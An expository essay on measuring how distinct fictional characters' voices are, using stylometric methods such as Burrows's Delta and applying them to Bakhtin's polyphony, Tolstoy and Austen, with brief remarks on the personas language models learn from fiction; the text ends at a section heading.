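# How distinguishable fictional characters' voices are, and what that implies for the personas language models learn

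## What a character voice is and how it is measured

A character voice is the set of wording features that distinguish one character's speech or writing from that of the others in the same work. Authorial style is the set of features that recur across everything an author writes, whoever is speaking. A novelist or playwright writes every line of dialogue, so habits of phrasing that the writer never notices may appear throughout the cast, however much the characters differ in age, occupation and temperament. Stylometry, which measures style by counting words, letter sequences or grammatical patterns, can be used to test how widely the characters share these habits.

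Alexander Pope thought readers could tell Shakespeare's characters apart by wording alone, even though one person wrote all the dialogue. In his *Preface to Shakespeare* of 1725, he wrote that if the printer had left out the speakers' names, a reader could have restored every one with certainty. He had less faith in the styles of authors. According to Craig's *Stylistic Analysis and Authorship Studies*, Pope thought it foolish to attribute a work by its style, apparently because a writer could so easily borrow someone else's. Samuel Johnson disagreed, telling James Boswell that everybody has a peculiar style, but that "a man must write a great deal to make his style obviously discernible". Craig judges that the measurements since then support a qualified version of Johnson's opinion about authors. Whether characters can be told apart by their wording is less settled.

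How much characters' voices differ also matters for language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. People wrote most of that text, and in much of it one person writes the lines of many characters. If the characters differ in wording, a model can predict their lines better by keeping track of who is speaking, but fiction contains fewer distinct voices than characters if they mostly sound like their author.

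### Author, narrator, character

The words of a novel can belong to the author, the narrator or the characters. The author is an actual person. The narrator is a role inside the text, the highest-level position from which someone tells the story. Margolin's handbook article *Narrator* notes that a reader can assign this role without knowing whether a human being or a computer program produced the words. The characters' speech is quoted within the narrator's account. In *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, Agatha Christie is the author, and the narrator is the murderer, who hides his guilt from the reader and reports what everyone else says. A play normally has no narrator, and the speaker's name appears before every speech, which makes drama convenient for counting.

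Measuring a character's voice in a novel requires deciding which words are the character's. Direct speech quotes the character, as in "I won't go now," she said. Indirect speech uses the narrator's grammar, as in She said that she would not go then. Free indirect speech, as in No, she wouldn't go now, keeps the character's exclamation and "now" but uses the narrator's pronoun and tense. Counting only the words inside quotation marks assigns all free indirect speech to the narrator, although in some novels it is a large part of what readers experience as a character's voice.

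McHale's handbook article *Speech Representation* stresses that direct speech in fiction is highly stylized, and that a few conventional features are often enough for readers to accept a line as dialect or a foreign accent. A character may therefore seem to have a strong voice because of a few conspicuous words, even if the rest of their sentences could belong to anyone in the book.

Wording also needs separating from topic, outlook and values. McHale reports the narratologist Wolf Schmid's list of features that can be used to assign a stretch of text to the narrator or to a character. It includes themes, value judgements, person, tense, the kind of speech act, and the style of vocabulary and syntax. Only the last of these is wording in the narrow sense. A priest and a gambler can talk about different things and want different things yet build their sentences in much the same way, while two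 sisters who agree about everything may differ in how often they say "but". The distinction matters for dialogism, Mikhail Bakhtin's term for writing in which the characters' voices and outlooks answer one another and do not merge into the author's, because a novel could have many independent outlooks without much difference in wording.

### From speeches to a distance

Most of the measurements rely on function words, the common grammatical words such as "the", "of", "I" and "but", which depend little on topic. The thirty most common words typically make up about a third of a text, according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Unravelling Emma*. It also describes how the literary scholar John Burrows found that words like "we" and "the" set Jane Austen's major characters apart. In *Textual Analysis*, Burrows compares these words to the threads of a handwoven rug, in which the overall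 colour matters rather than any single thread. Writers also choose function words with little conscious attention, which makes them hard to fake.

Researchers first collect each character's speeches into one file, without stage directions. They then decide how to count variant spellings, contractions and words with more than one use. *Style, statistics, and new models of authorship* (Craig, 2009) counts the old form "Ile" as one "I" and one "will", and Burrows counts the "to" in "to go" separately from the "to" in "to London". A program then counts each function word and divides by the length of the part, giving percentages that can be compared between long and short parts.

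Percentages alone are a poor basis for comparison, since "the" is so much more frequent than "but" that differences in "the" would drown everything else. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows’s Delta in literary authorship attribution*, found that without rescaling, words below about the hundredth place in the frequency list contribute next to nothing. The usual remedy is the z-score:

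z = (f − μ) / σ

Here f is the word's frequency in one character's speech, μ is its mean frequency across all the characters being compared, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the characters' frequencies vary around that mean. A z-score of +1 means that the character's frequency for the word is one standard deviation above the mean.

Burrows's Delta, which he introduced in 2002 for identifying authors, boils two such profiles down to one number. For characters A and B and a list of n words:

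Δ(A, B) = ( |z₁(A) − z₁(B)| + |z₂(A) − z₂(B)| + … + |zₙ(A) − zₙ(B)| ) / n

Delta is the mean of the absolute differences between the z-scores, the definition Hoover quotes in *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'*. Evert and colleagues use the sum instead of the mean, which keeps the distances in the same order as long as the word list stays fixed.

This example uses three words and invented numbers to show the arithmetic. The Captain, the Widow and the Clerk are part of a larger cast, and the means and standard deviations come from the whole cast. Frequencies are percentages, with z-scores in brackets.

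| Word | Mean (μ) | Standard deviation (σ) | Captain | Widow | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 (−1.0) | 3.8 (+1.0) | 2.6 (−0.5) |
| I | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 (+1.0) | 3.5 (−0.5) | 4.5 (+0.5) |
| but | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 (+1.0) | 0.7 (−0.5) | 1.1 (+1.5) |

Between the Captain and the Widow, the differences in z-scores are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.5, so Delta is 5.0 / 3, or about 1.67. Between the Captain and the Clerk, all three differences are 0.5, so Delta is 0.5, and the Captain talks more like the Clerk than like the Widow. Because z-scores divide by each word's standard deviation, "but" and "I" add the same amount to the distance between the Captain and the Widow, even though the two characters differ by only 0.3 percentage points on "but" and by 1.5 on "I".

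Stein and Argamon point out in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* that the mean μ cancels when one z-score is subtracted from another. Delta therefore adds up the absolute differences in each word's frequency, divided by that word's standard deviation σ, which makes it a scaled Manhattan distance. The distance between two characters still depends on the rest of the cast, because σ is calculated from all the characters. Adding one very eccentric speaker increases σ for the words that speaker overuses, which reduces the measured distances between the other characters.

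To judge whether 1.67 is a large distance between the Captain and the Widow, we need a baseline, which we can get by splitting the Captain's part in two and measuring the distance between the halves. If the halves are 0.3 apart, 1.67 is a considerable difference in voice, but if they are 1.5 apart, it is hardly a difference at all.

The method works well for whole books. Evert and colleagues tested it on three collections of 75 novels, one each in English, French and German, with three novels by each of 25 authors. A variant that compares the angle between two profiles grouped most of the novels with the right author across a wide range of word-list lengths. In a later paper, *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution* (2017), they found that the pattern of deviations across many common words mattered more than the size of the deviations or any particular word.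 If the same holds for characters, a catchphrase is weak evidence of a voice.

### Maps, trees and scores

A table with a hundred words and fifty characters is too big to take in, so researchers reduce it with principal components analysis (PCA), which replaces many measurements that rise and fall together with a few combined ones. Craig gives the example of height and weight, which are so closely related that one new variable, size, captures most of the information in both. He then applies PCA to the twelve most common words in 25 Shakespeare plays. The strongest component accounts for 33% of the variation and the next for 19%, where chance would give each about 8%. The strongest component has "I", "you", "is" and "it" at one end and "of", "and" and "the" at the other, and the history plays all lie towards the "of" and "the" end. Craig interprets this as a contrast between characters dealing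 with each other and characters describing things, though PCA itself produces only weights and positions.

Cluster analysis instead arranges texts in a tree. It joins the two most similar texts first, then the next most similar, and so on until all the texts are connected. Burrows applied it to 40 long poems from the seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, comparing how often each poem used each of 150 common words. Seventeen of the poems had at least one companion by the same known poet, and the analysis correctly grouped 13 of them by author.

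Maps and trees leave the judging to the eye. A classifier gives a score. It is a program that learns from samples with the speaker's name attached and then has to name the speaker of samples it has not seen. Suppose it credits the Captain with 40 speeches, of which 30 really are his, while his part contains 60. Its precision, the share of its guesses that are right, is 0.75. Its recall, the share of his speeches that it found, is 0.5. The F1 score balances the two:

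F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here the score is 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether a score is good depends on the size of the cast. Random guessing among ten characters with equal parts would score about 0.1, and among two, about 0.5. An average over the cast can also be misleading if long parts weigh more than short ones, because a program that always identifies the main character but never the minor ones can still score well.

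Some studies measure how well a method ranks pairs of samples rather than how often it names the right character. They report AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the method ranks a pair by the same character above a pair by different characters, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The curve, as Stein and Argamon explain, plots true matches accepted against false ones accepted as the threshold loosens. An AUC of 70% therefore can't be compared directly with an F1 of 0.7.

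All these methods can give misleading results if the program is tested on the same samples it was trained on, because it may have learned only the peculiarities of those samples. Craig recommends holding some samples back for testing, as many as a tenth.

### What can pass for a voice

Several things besides voice can make two characters' counts differ, and every study of dialogue has to deal with them.

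The most basic limit on measuring a character's voice is how much the character says. Attribution becomes less accurate as texts get shorter, as Burrows found even with poems. Hoover used samples of about 25,000 words of narration per novel, and few characters speak nearly that much. If a character speaks only 500 words, a word with a true rate of 1% would appear five times on average, but could appear two or nine times by chance.

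Topic words and names can also identify a character. A gardener says "roses" and a valet says his master's name, so a classifier can identify both from those words without learning anything about how they build a sentence. Relying on function words reduces this problem but doesn't quite remove it. Hoover tested Delta on 20 American novels, with 22 candidate authors, and got 19 right only after removing words that had more than 70% of their occurrences in a single text. Removing personal pronouns also helped.

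Pronouns are also awkward because they depend on who is talking to whom, and in what kind of work. Burrows split his common words into a group of 54, chiefly articles, pronouns and inflected verbs, and a group of 69, chiefly connectives and intensifiers. When he added plays and private letters to the 40 poems, the first group sorted about 90% of the texts by genre. The second group had worked well for identifying who wrote the poems, but in the mixed collection it matched only 17 of the 38 texts that had a counterpart by the same author. Jonathan Swift's letters to Esther Vanhomrigh ("Vanessa") did not even pair with his letters to Archbishop King.

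A servant who mostly answers questions will use "you" and "I" differently from a general who makes speeches, and it is debatable whether that difference reflects the character's voice or only the situation. Leaving pronouns out of the measurement makes the test stricter but discards some real information.

The last mistake, and the easiest to make, is to pick features because they separate the characters being compared. With hundreds of words to choose from, a researcher can always find a few that do this for any two characters. Craig lists choosing the tests and features that favour one's case, and ignoring the rest, among the standard pitfalls of attribution. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the word list beforehand, or by testing it on speeches that weren't used to choose it.

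### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

Researchers can compare characters within one work to test whether the Captain's voice differs from the Widow's, or compare one author's characters with another's to test whether the Captain and the Widow both sound like their author. Both can be true. The Captain and the Widow are 1.67 apart. If every character by a rival playwright were at least 3 away from both, the two would have distinct voices but still share their author's style.

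Craig's 2009 study is a clear example of comparing characters between authors. It used PCA on 40 function words to map characters who speak more than a thousand words, 199 from 27 Shakespeare plays and 62 from seven plays by John Fletcher. A line across the map separated every Shakespeare character from every Fletcher character except the Sullen Shepherd in *The Faithful Shepherdess*. The map placed Hamlet with Polonius, and Falstaff with Prince Hal. However, Craig chose the 40 words because the two playwrights use them at different rates, so the map shows little about how far Hamlet and Polonius differ on other words.

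His test on *Henry VIII*, which Shakespeare and Fletcher wrote together, is stronger because the test words were chosen without using the play's characters. Each playwright wrote over a thousand words for each of King Henry, Queen Katherine and Cardinal Wolsey. For all three, the Shakespeare portions fell among Shakespeare's characters and the Fletcher portions among Fletcher's. At least on these words, the playwright made more difference to Katherine's lines than the character did.

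Texts by the same author do not always group together. In the mixed collection of poems, plays and letters, an act of William Congreve's *The Way of the World* did not pair with an act of his *Love for Love*. Its aristocrats talked more like those in a comedy by Sir Charles Sedley than like Congreve's own squires and citizens, which Burrows attributes to Congreve's keen ear for social registers. Writers who deliberately disguise their style have had mixed results. Craig cites one study in which Henry Fielding's parody of Samuel Richardson came somewhat closer to Richardson's style but still grouped with Fielding's work, and another in which the second of two novels that Romain Gary published as Émile Ajar had a profile of common words distinct from the rest of his work.

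Both comparisons have counterparts in language models. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. Later stages, called post-training, make it an assistant. A persona is the set of traits, values and style that stay consistent across one speaker's text, whether the speaker is real or simulated. The assistant persona is the one a post-trained model shows by default when it answers users. Whether pretraining teaches a model many distinct personas is debated, and such personas would differ in more than wording.

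## Dostoevsky and Tolstoy: independent characters and distinct wording

The Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin built the best-known theory of voices in fiction on a contrast between Fyodor Dostoevsky and Leo Tolstoy. He published it in 1929 and expanded it in 1963 as *Problems of Dostoevsky's Poetics*, which appeared in Croatian as Bahtin's *Problemi poetike Dostojevskoga* (2020). He starts by noting that critics kept arguing with Dostoevsky's characters, as if Ivan Karamazov or Raskolnikov, the murderer in *Crime and Punishment*, had written philosophical works. Bakhtin quotes the German critic Julius Meier-Graefe, who doubted that anyone had ever thought of joining a conversation in Flaubert's *Sentimental Education* but said that everybody argues with Raskolnikov.

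Bakhtin thought these critics were responding to a real feature of the structure of Dostoevsky's novels, which he called polyphony, after music in which several melodies run at once. He defined it as a plurality of "independent and unmerged voices". In most novels, he argued, a character's opinions help to portray the character, advance the plot or express the author's own views. In Dostoevsky's novels, what a character says about himself and the world has as much authority as an author's statements normally have, and the character can disagree with the author.

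Bakhtin calls the opposite kind of writing, in which the author's judgement is final, monologic. His example is Tolstoy's story "Three Deaths", in which a rich noblewoman, a coachman and a tree die. Each life is closed to the others, and only Tolstoy can compare them. In Bakhtin's account, Tolstoy talks about his characters but never with them, so they cannot answer his verdict. The blog post *Tolstoy's three deaths* (2009) reprints part of this analysis.

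"Three Deaths" is a slightly too convenient example for the argument. Shukman (1984), in *Bakhtin and Tolstoy*, calls it a particularly choice example of Tolstoy's barely concealed didacticism. Bakhtin admitted that the long novels are more complicated, with characters who have their own fields of vision and voices that nearly fuse with the author's, but he insisted that the novel as a whole still encloses them. Shukman points out that Bakhtin had earlier put Pierre from *War and Peace* and Levin from *Anna Karenina* in the same category as nearly all of Dostoevsky's characters, those who "take possession of the author", in an essay from the early 1920s. By the mid-1930s he was describing Tolstoy's own prose as sharply dialogic, because in it Tolstoy argues with the reader's assumptions and with conventional ways of writing about war.

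*The Tolstoy Connection in Bakhtin* (Cambridge University Press, published online in 2020) concludes that Bakhtin is not a particularly good reader of Tolstoy, though he makes provocative use of the contrast between Tolstoy and Dostoevsky. His ranking of the two novelists is therefore shaky. But his distinction between characters who have their own outlook and characters who serve as examples in someone else's doesn't depend on whether he was fair to Tolstoy.

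### What Bakhtin grants about wording

In his chapter on discourse, Bakhtin grants that Dostoevsky's novels, despite their independent characters, contain fewer dialects, social styles and professional jargons than those of monologic writers such as Tolstoy. The characters can even seem to speak a single language, their author's, and Tolstoy was one of the readers who complained about this.

Bakhtin didn't regard this as a failing. He argued that strongly marked speech is most useful to a writer who wants to present a character as a finished object, fixed from outside. If a character lisps, or says "as it were" in every sentence, readers notice how he talks and pay less attention to whether he is right.

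The argument rests on a classification of how words are used in prose. Direct discourse, such as an author's plain statement, is simply about its subject. Objectified discourse is also about its subject, but the author displays it as somebody's typical or colourful way of talking. According to Bakhtin, it is usually the direct speech of characters. In double-voiced discourse, such as parody, a writer gives another person's words a second purpose while the reader still recognizes the original one.

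Characters' speech can be objectified to different degrees, which Bakhtin illustrates by comparing Prince Andrei in *War and Peace* with Akaky Akakievich, the poor copying clerk in Nikolai Gogol's "The Overcoat". Readers can take Andrei's opinions seriously as opinions, but Akaky hardly has any. Gogol says he speaks mainly in prepositions, adverbs and particles with no meaning. Those are function words, so a stylometric program would easily distinguish his speech from other characters'. He would score very well on the current measures of character voice, even though he is about as far as a character can get from having an independent voice in Bakhtin's sense.

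Bakhtin makes the same point with two pairs of sentences. The first is "Life is good" written twice. As language, it is one statement repeated, but if two people say it, the second speaker is agreeing with the first, and agreement is a dialogic relation. The second pair is "Life is good" and "Life is not good". These contradict each other, but one person could assert both as two sides of a single argument, and then there would be no dialogue. Bakhtin therefore held that linguistics alone could not describe dialogic relations and proposed a separate discipline, "metalinguistics", to study them. Burrows's Delta would be zero for the first pair and above zero for the second.

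A character can therefore have either an independent outlook or a distinctive vocabulary without the other. Valentinova (2022), in *The Stylistic Signs of a Polyphonic Text*, goes further than Bakhtin and argues that style in polyphonic writing stops characterising people, so that a hero becomes difficult and sometimes impossible to identify by his style of speech. If she is right, a measure of dialogism based on distinctive wording could rank novels in roughly the opposite order to Bakhtin's.

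That is a problem for any attempt to score dialogism by how easily a program can tell the speakers apart, including a classification study of plays that starts from Bakhtin's ideas. Bakhtin thought that drama consists almost entirely of objectified speech, and that when two characters in a play clash, both positions remain under the author's final authority. By his account, a play could have speakers who sound very different and still be monologic. Similarly, a persona defined by its values, which some researchers try to train into language models, is different from one defined by its style.

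The counts are still useful, because outlooks usually leave some trace in wording. A character who doubts everything will probably use more negatives and questions than one who doubts nothing. But testing whether characters are independent would require looking at what they assert, how other characters answer them, and whether the narrator or the plot settles the matter. It would also require allowing for the possibility that polyphony is itself a habit. Lunacharsky (1929), a Soviet critic and politician, reviewed the first edition of Bakhtin's book and described the features that interested Bakhtin as arising almost involuntarily from Dostoevsky's social and psychological nature. On that view, Dostoevsky lets characters answer back in novel after novel, much as he might reuse a favourite conjunction.

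### Who speaks and who perceives

Wording and outlook can also differ in narration, where no quotation marks show whose words are whose. The French narratologist Gérard Genette distinguished who speaks in a passage from who perceives. A narrator can describe a room in their own words but include only what a frightened child standing in it would notice. The passage is then limited to the child's perspective, even if the vocabulary is an adult's.

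Free indirect discourse goes further and puts the character's own speech or thought into the narrator's grammar. *Conversation, characterisation and corpus linguistics* (Hubbard, 2002) recasts a refusal from Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* in several forms to show how the wording changes. The direct speech "I am afraid that I cannot go to Cleveland" becomes "She would not be able to go to Cleveland" in free indirect speech.

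The refusal still belongs to Elinor Dashwood, the more prudent of the novel's two sisters, but only "go to Cleveland" is unchanged from the nine-word direct version. Both uses of "I" are gone, along with "am", "that" and the polite "afraid", and these small words are much of what someone counting function words would use to recognise Elinor. The sentence preserves her judgement of the situation better than her voice. Without the surrounding conversation, a reader could take it for the narrator's own statement about Elinor's travel arrangements.

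A narrator can also borrow a character's wording. James Joyce's story "The Dead" opens: "Lily, the caretaker's daughter, was literally run off her feet." The sentence describes Lily from outside and reports nothing that she says or thinks, yet, as the critic Hugh Kenner pointed out, "literally" is her word. A careful narrator would know that she was not literally run off her feet.

Richard Walsh's theory of narrative voice, which Hartley takes up in *Style in the Novel* (2018), distinguishes three senses of "voice" that are often confused. Instance is the act of telling, idiom is a characteristic way of talking, and interpellation is the position from which the text leads the reader to see its world. Stylometry measures idiom, while Bakhtin's claim about Dostoevsky is largely about something closer to interpellation. This is one reason stylometric findings and Bakhtin's account can differ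 on the same novel without either being wrong.

Some books also deliberately tie a character's wording to their outlook. The linguist Roger Fowler used the term "mind style" for a style that shows how a particular mind works. Toolan (2013), in *Is Style in Short Fiction Different from Style in Long Fiction?*, gives as examples the autistic boy's narration in Mark Haddon's *The Curious Incident of the Dog in the Night-time* and the opening section of William Faulkner's *The Sound and the Fury*, which presents the world as the severely disabled Benjy experiences it.

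In the passage that Toolan quotes, Benjy's sister Caddy comes through a gate, and in the narration she "smelled like leaves". The narration joins events with "then" and "and" without explaining them. When Caddy asks Benjy whether he came to meet her, that question and the next both end in full stops. Benjy's way of perceiving the world has changed the punctuation of Caddy's speech, so a count of her question marks would reflect his perception as well as her voice.

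Even this voice isn't quite Benjy's. Toolan points out that Benjy is illiterate and has almost no language, yet the section has orderly sentences and paragraphs. The words are Faulkner's equivalent for an experience that Benjy could not put into words. Mind style can therefore make one section of a novel sound different from the rest without recording how any character talks.

Readers have plenty of evidence about a character besides wording. According to Hubbard's summary, Jonathan Culpeper, a linguist who works mainly on drama, sorts this evidence into three kinds of cue. Authorial cues come fairly directly from the writer, as in stage directions. Explicit cues are what characters say about themselves or each other. Implicit cues are what readers must infer from how a character uses language.

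Novels need a finer division, because a narrator can intervene much more than a playwright can. Hubbard therefore divides authorial cues into explicit and implicit ones as well. Austen gives an explicit authorial cue when she introduces Elinor as having "coolness of judgement", and an implicit one when she describes something Elinor does and leaves the reader to draw the conclusion. The way Elinor phrases her own remarks is an implicit cue from the character, which is the only kind stylometry is meant to measure.

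Pope's boast about Shakespeare could therefore reflect what the characters say rather than how they word it. Without speakers' names, the characters in a play still announce their plans, insult each other's looks and mention their own daughters. A reader could restore most of the names from such remarks, even if everyone in the play used "the" and "but" at the same rate. Readers seldom know which cues their impression came from, so their confidence that a cast has distinct voices is poor evidence about wording.

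### Counting in narration and in *War and Peace*

Two computational studies from 2017 examine the boundary between narration and speech. *Dialogism in the Novel*, by Muzny, Algee-Hewitt and Jurafsky, treats dialogism as a relation between narration and quotation, and compares the language of the two. This captures part of what Bakhtin meant, since a narrator whose language absorbs everyone else's leaves little room for other voices. But it cannot distinguish one character from another. If every character spoke the same slang and the narrator wrote formally, the novel would show a large gap between quotation and narration even though it had only two voices.

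In *Using Models of Lexical Style to Quantify Free Indirect Discourse in Modernist Fiction*, Brooke, Hammond and Hirst tested free indirect discourse itself, using passages that students had marked in Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* and Joyce's "The Dead". Such passages are too short for reliable counts of common words, and much of a character's presence in them comes from rarer words and phrases, like Lily's "literally". The researchers therefore used the books in Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright texts, to learn the stylistic associations of a very large vocabulary. They then scored the passages on six aspects of style, such as how colloquial or abstract the words are.

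Free indirect discourse scored as a mixture of narration and direct speech, as literary theory had long maintained. But two modernist works are a small sample, and both authors are famous for the technique. An average score also doesn't show how the voices are mixed. A passage would score halfway between narrator and character if every sentence blended the two voices, or if most sentences were plain narration and a few were almost entirely in Lily's voice.

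Researchers measured character speech in Tolstoy directly by applying Delta to the five characters who speak most often in *War and Peace*: Pierre Bezukhov, Prince Andrei, his sister Princess Marya, Natasha Rostova and her brother Nikolai. They split each character's speeches into parts and used Delta to match them. Guessing would be correct about one time in five. They tried sixteen word lists, ranging from the 25 most common words to the 100 most common. Delta matched four of the five characters with thirteen of the lists and all five with the other three.

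That result is good but coarse, since a single error lowers accuracy by twenty percentage points and the sixteen lists overlap heavily. With fifteen characters, the best settings matched ten, while guessing would match about one. Some of the success also comes from Russian grammar. Past-tense verbs and many adjectives show the speaker's sex, and the program was less likely to confuse characters of different sexes.

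Among the five characters, Delta most often confused Marya with Natasha and Andrei with Pierre. Andrei and Pierre argue on a ferry about whether there is any point in trying to do good, and few readers would mix up their beliefs, yet they use common words in similar ways. Bakhtin's distinction allows for this combination of distinct beliefs and similar wording, though here it appears in Tolstoy, whom he considered monologic.

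A less flattering explanation is that people in the same conversation share its subject and tone. The researchers noticed that the characters Delta confused often talk to each other. Li and Kellogg (2019), in *How do novels hang together?*, found a related effect in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, where the heroine, Dorothea, speaks differently to her future husband than to her little sister, as part of a wider difference between how she addresses men and women. Li and Kellogg argue that characters stay true to themselves through such variation. If they are right, a single profile of Dorothea averages over several ways of talking, and some of the distance between two characters in any novel depends on whom each of them talks to.

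The *War and Peace* researchers also tried four features that ignore vocabulary: average length in words, the share of exclamations, the share of questions, and the amount of punctuation. These features were less accurate than Delta at identifying the five main characters, and they produced different errors. Natasha now resembled her boisterous brother Nikolai instead of the melancholy Marya. Pierre was closer to Marya than to Andrei, and in a larger cast Andrei was near Napoleon, whom he idolises for much of the book. The researchers suggest that such features capture temperament better than common words do. That is plausible, but they had read the novel before they interpreted the map, and with fifteen or thirty characters on it, some neighbouring characters were bound to seem meaningfully alike.

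Tolstoy's main characters are fairly easy to tell apart by the common words they use, which fits what Bakhtin says about linguistic variety in Tolstoy. Testing his claim that Dostoevsky's characters differ less in their language would require the same measurement on Dostoevsky, with speaking parts of similar length and casts of similar size. If Valentinova is right, the program should make clearly more mistakes on Dostoevsky. If it made fewer, Bakhtin would have been wrong about Dostoevsky's language, but his case for the independence of Raskolnikov and Ivan Karamazov would not be affected.

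## Jane Austen's characters: the first measurements of dialogue

In *Computation into Criticism* (1987), John Burrows measured the dialogue in Jane Austen's six novels and her unfinished "Sanditon". According to Marilyn Butler's review in the London Review of Books, his sample included 47 characters who each speak more than 2,000 words, plus Eleanor Tilney of *Northanger Abbey*, who speaks 1,938. Other sources, such as van Dalen-Oskam's *Epistolary voices*, put the number of characters at 44.

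Burrows used only the thirty most common words in the dialogue. They were eight personal pronouns, six auxiliary verb forms, five prepositions, three conjunctions, two adverbs, "the", "a", and four words with several uses each ("to", "that", "for" and "all").

This was fifteen years before he introduced Delta, and he compared characters by correlation. Šeļa, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *From stage to page*, describe the technique as a linear regression on two sets of logged frequencies. For characters A and B, let xᵢ be the logarithm of word i's frequency in A's speech and yᵢ the logarithm of its frequency in B's. Each word then becomes a point on a graph, and the correlation measures how close the thirty points come to a straight line:

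r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

x̄ and ȳ are the averages of A's and B's thirty logged frequencies. If r is 1, the points lie exactly on a rising line, and if it is near 0, how often A uses a word does not help predict how often B uses it. Because the frequencies are logged, equal ratios appear as equal distances from the diagonal. If B says a word eight times as often as A, the point lies about 0.9 units (log₁₀ 8) above the diagonal, whether the rates are 1 and 8 per thousand or 5 and 40.

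Unlike Delta, the correlation between two characters doesn't depend on who else is in the cast. But all English speakers say "the" more often than "at", so any two characters will correlate to some degree. A single correlation therefore means little until we compare it with those for other pairs.

Forty-eight characters make 1,128 pairs. *‘An ocean where each kind. . .’* (Burrows, 1989) describes how to put the correlations between characters into a table, extract the main directions of difference by eigen analysis (the mathematics behind PCA), and plot the result as a map.

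### Lydia Bennet, Mr Collins and Admiral Croft

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Lydia Bennet is the heroine's reckless youngest sister and Mr Collins is a pompous clergyman. Lydia says "was" at eight times Collins's rate, chiefly because she tells stories about herself. Collins says "her" at almost eight times Lydia's rate because he talks so often about his patroness, Lady Catherine de Bourgh. He also says "that" more than three times as often as Lydia, while she uses "at", "but" and "and" more often than he does.

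Lady Catherine says "we", "us" and "our" less than anyone else in the sample, at 2.13 times per thousand words. The sociable Admiral Croft of *Persuasion* says them most, at 24.58. If each character spoke 2,000 words, she would use these words about four times and he would use them about 49 times, too large a difference to attribute to chance.

*Individualized Speech Patterns in Austen's Novels* (Gaither, 2024) reports a talk by Sue Scott that drew on more of Burrows's findings. Lady Catherine has the highest rate of "I". The characters who use "very" and "quite" most often tend to lack resolve, among them the hypochondriac Mr Woodhouse and the impressionable Harriet Smith in *Emma*. When Harriet decides to refuse a proposal she would like to accept, she says, "I have now quite determined, and really almost made up my mind".

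These examples are convincing partly because they fit what readers already think of the characters. But the same count can have quite different causes, which a frequency table can't distinguish. Like the Admiral, Mrs Elton in *Emma* uses "we", but she does it to claim status, as when she tells Jane Fairfax that "we" cannot allow her to fetch her own letters.

On the map, Emma's speech was closest to Austen's narration. Burrows described a gradual change across the map from Harriet's garrulous speech, through civil and articulate speakers, to Collins's pomposity. Although Fanny Price is the serious heroine of *Mansfield Park*, she was among the fools and chatterers, which Butler attributed to her childish way of speaking. Most of the men were on the formal side, and many of the women were on the other. Butler wondered whether thirty grammatical words could represent the language as a whole,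 or whether the choice of those words had exaggerated Austen's commitment to logic and correctness.

Burrows also measured how much each character's speech changes during a novel, and interpreted the changes as deliberate characterisation. The five speakers whose speech changed most included Marianne Dashwood, Mr Knightley and Emma, who all plausibly learn something. Mrs Norris and Mrs Bennet came next, although they learn nothing. Their high scores suggest that some of the measured change comes from changes of subject or company, or from chance.

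### Control over words that nobody notices

The result surprised people because it involved very common words. Craig recounts that, until computers made the counting practical, researchers assumed the frequencies of such words varied only trivially from text to text. The statistician Udny Yule, who counted by hand in the 1940s, suspected that including words like "the" and "is" would only obscure differences between authors, though he called this pure speculation (quoted in Graves 2005, *Vocabulary Profiles of Letters and Novels of Jane Austen and her Contemporaries*).

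The finding also posed a problem for authorship research, which relies on common words because writers seldom attend to them. Austen's characters differed in their use of these words, so either she controlled that use or it could vary from character to character without her noticing.

Burrows rejected the assumption that writers choose very common words unconsciously. His counts can't settle the matter, because there is a simpler explanation for the differences between characters. Austen could have consciously chosen grammatical structures that required those words. Collins's sentences average 29 words, while most characters in *Pride and Prejudice* average between 11 and 17. Long, laborious sentences need a lot of conjunctions to hold them together, so "that" would become frequent in his speech without Austen deciding that it should. Similarly, if Lydia tells anecdotes, she will need the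 past tense. Rybicki, in *Visualizing Literature*, makes the general point that very common words bring whole grammatical structures with them.

This explanation implies that some of the differences between characters come from what they are doing. Mrs Gardiner and Mr Darcy average about 18 words per sentence partly because each writes a long letter, and Burrows counted quoted letters as direct speech. If Lydia had to write to a bishop, she would probably use "was" less and "that" more. This would narrow the gap between her and Collins, although readers might still recognise her.

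It also allows an author to vary some words between characters while using others consistently. Graves had a program try millions of word sets to find those that best separated novels by Austen, Fanny Burney and Maria Edgeworth. "The", "and" and "a" were poor choices. The final set of twelve included "on", "upon", "again" and "however". Measured by these words, each author's private letters also resembled her novels, though Edgeworth's did so less closely. The letters are a fair test because the program did not use them to choose the words. Words that do little to identify Austen may still help to separate Lydia from Collins.

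### How other novelists compared

Burrows applied the same measurements to three later novels: *The Waves* by Virginia Woolf, *Howards End* by E. M. Forster and *The Awkward Age* by Henry James. He added two modern imitations of Austen's period, Georgette Heyer's *Frederica* and a completion of "Sanditon" by "Another Lady". Austen's characters differed from one another more than Forster's did, and considerably more than James's. Woolf's six speakers were even closer to each other and to her narration. Heyer's speakers were basically of two kinds, adult and infantile.

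The characters' dialogue also showed who had written it. Graves quotes Burrows's conclusion that "the characters of each novel make a distinct 'family group'". The talkative Miss Bates of *Emma* sounds very different from the witty Henry Tilney of *Northanger Abbey*, but both would be out of place in E. M. Forster's *Howards End*. Burrows and Craig later found that authorship also limits how much characters vary in plays.

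The ranking of novelists is less secure than the family groups. Butler objected that the controls all came much later than Austen, and that strongly individual characters had gone out of fashion by 1900. She wanted comparisons with Burney, Edgeworth and Walter Scott, some of whose characters speak in dialect, which Austen avoided. Without those comparisons, Austen's lead over James could reflect her period more than her skill. *The Waves* is an especially odd control, because its speakers deliver formal soliloquies and hardly converse, and Woolf may not have been trying to make them talk differently.

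### Sienkiewicz in Polish and English

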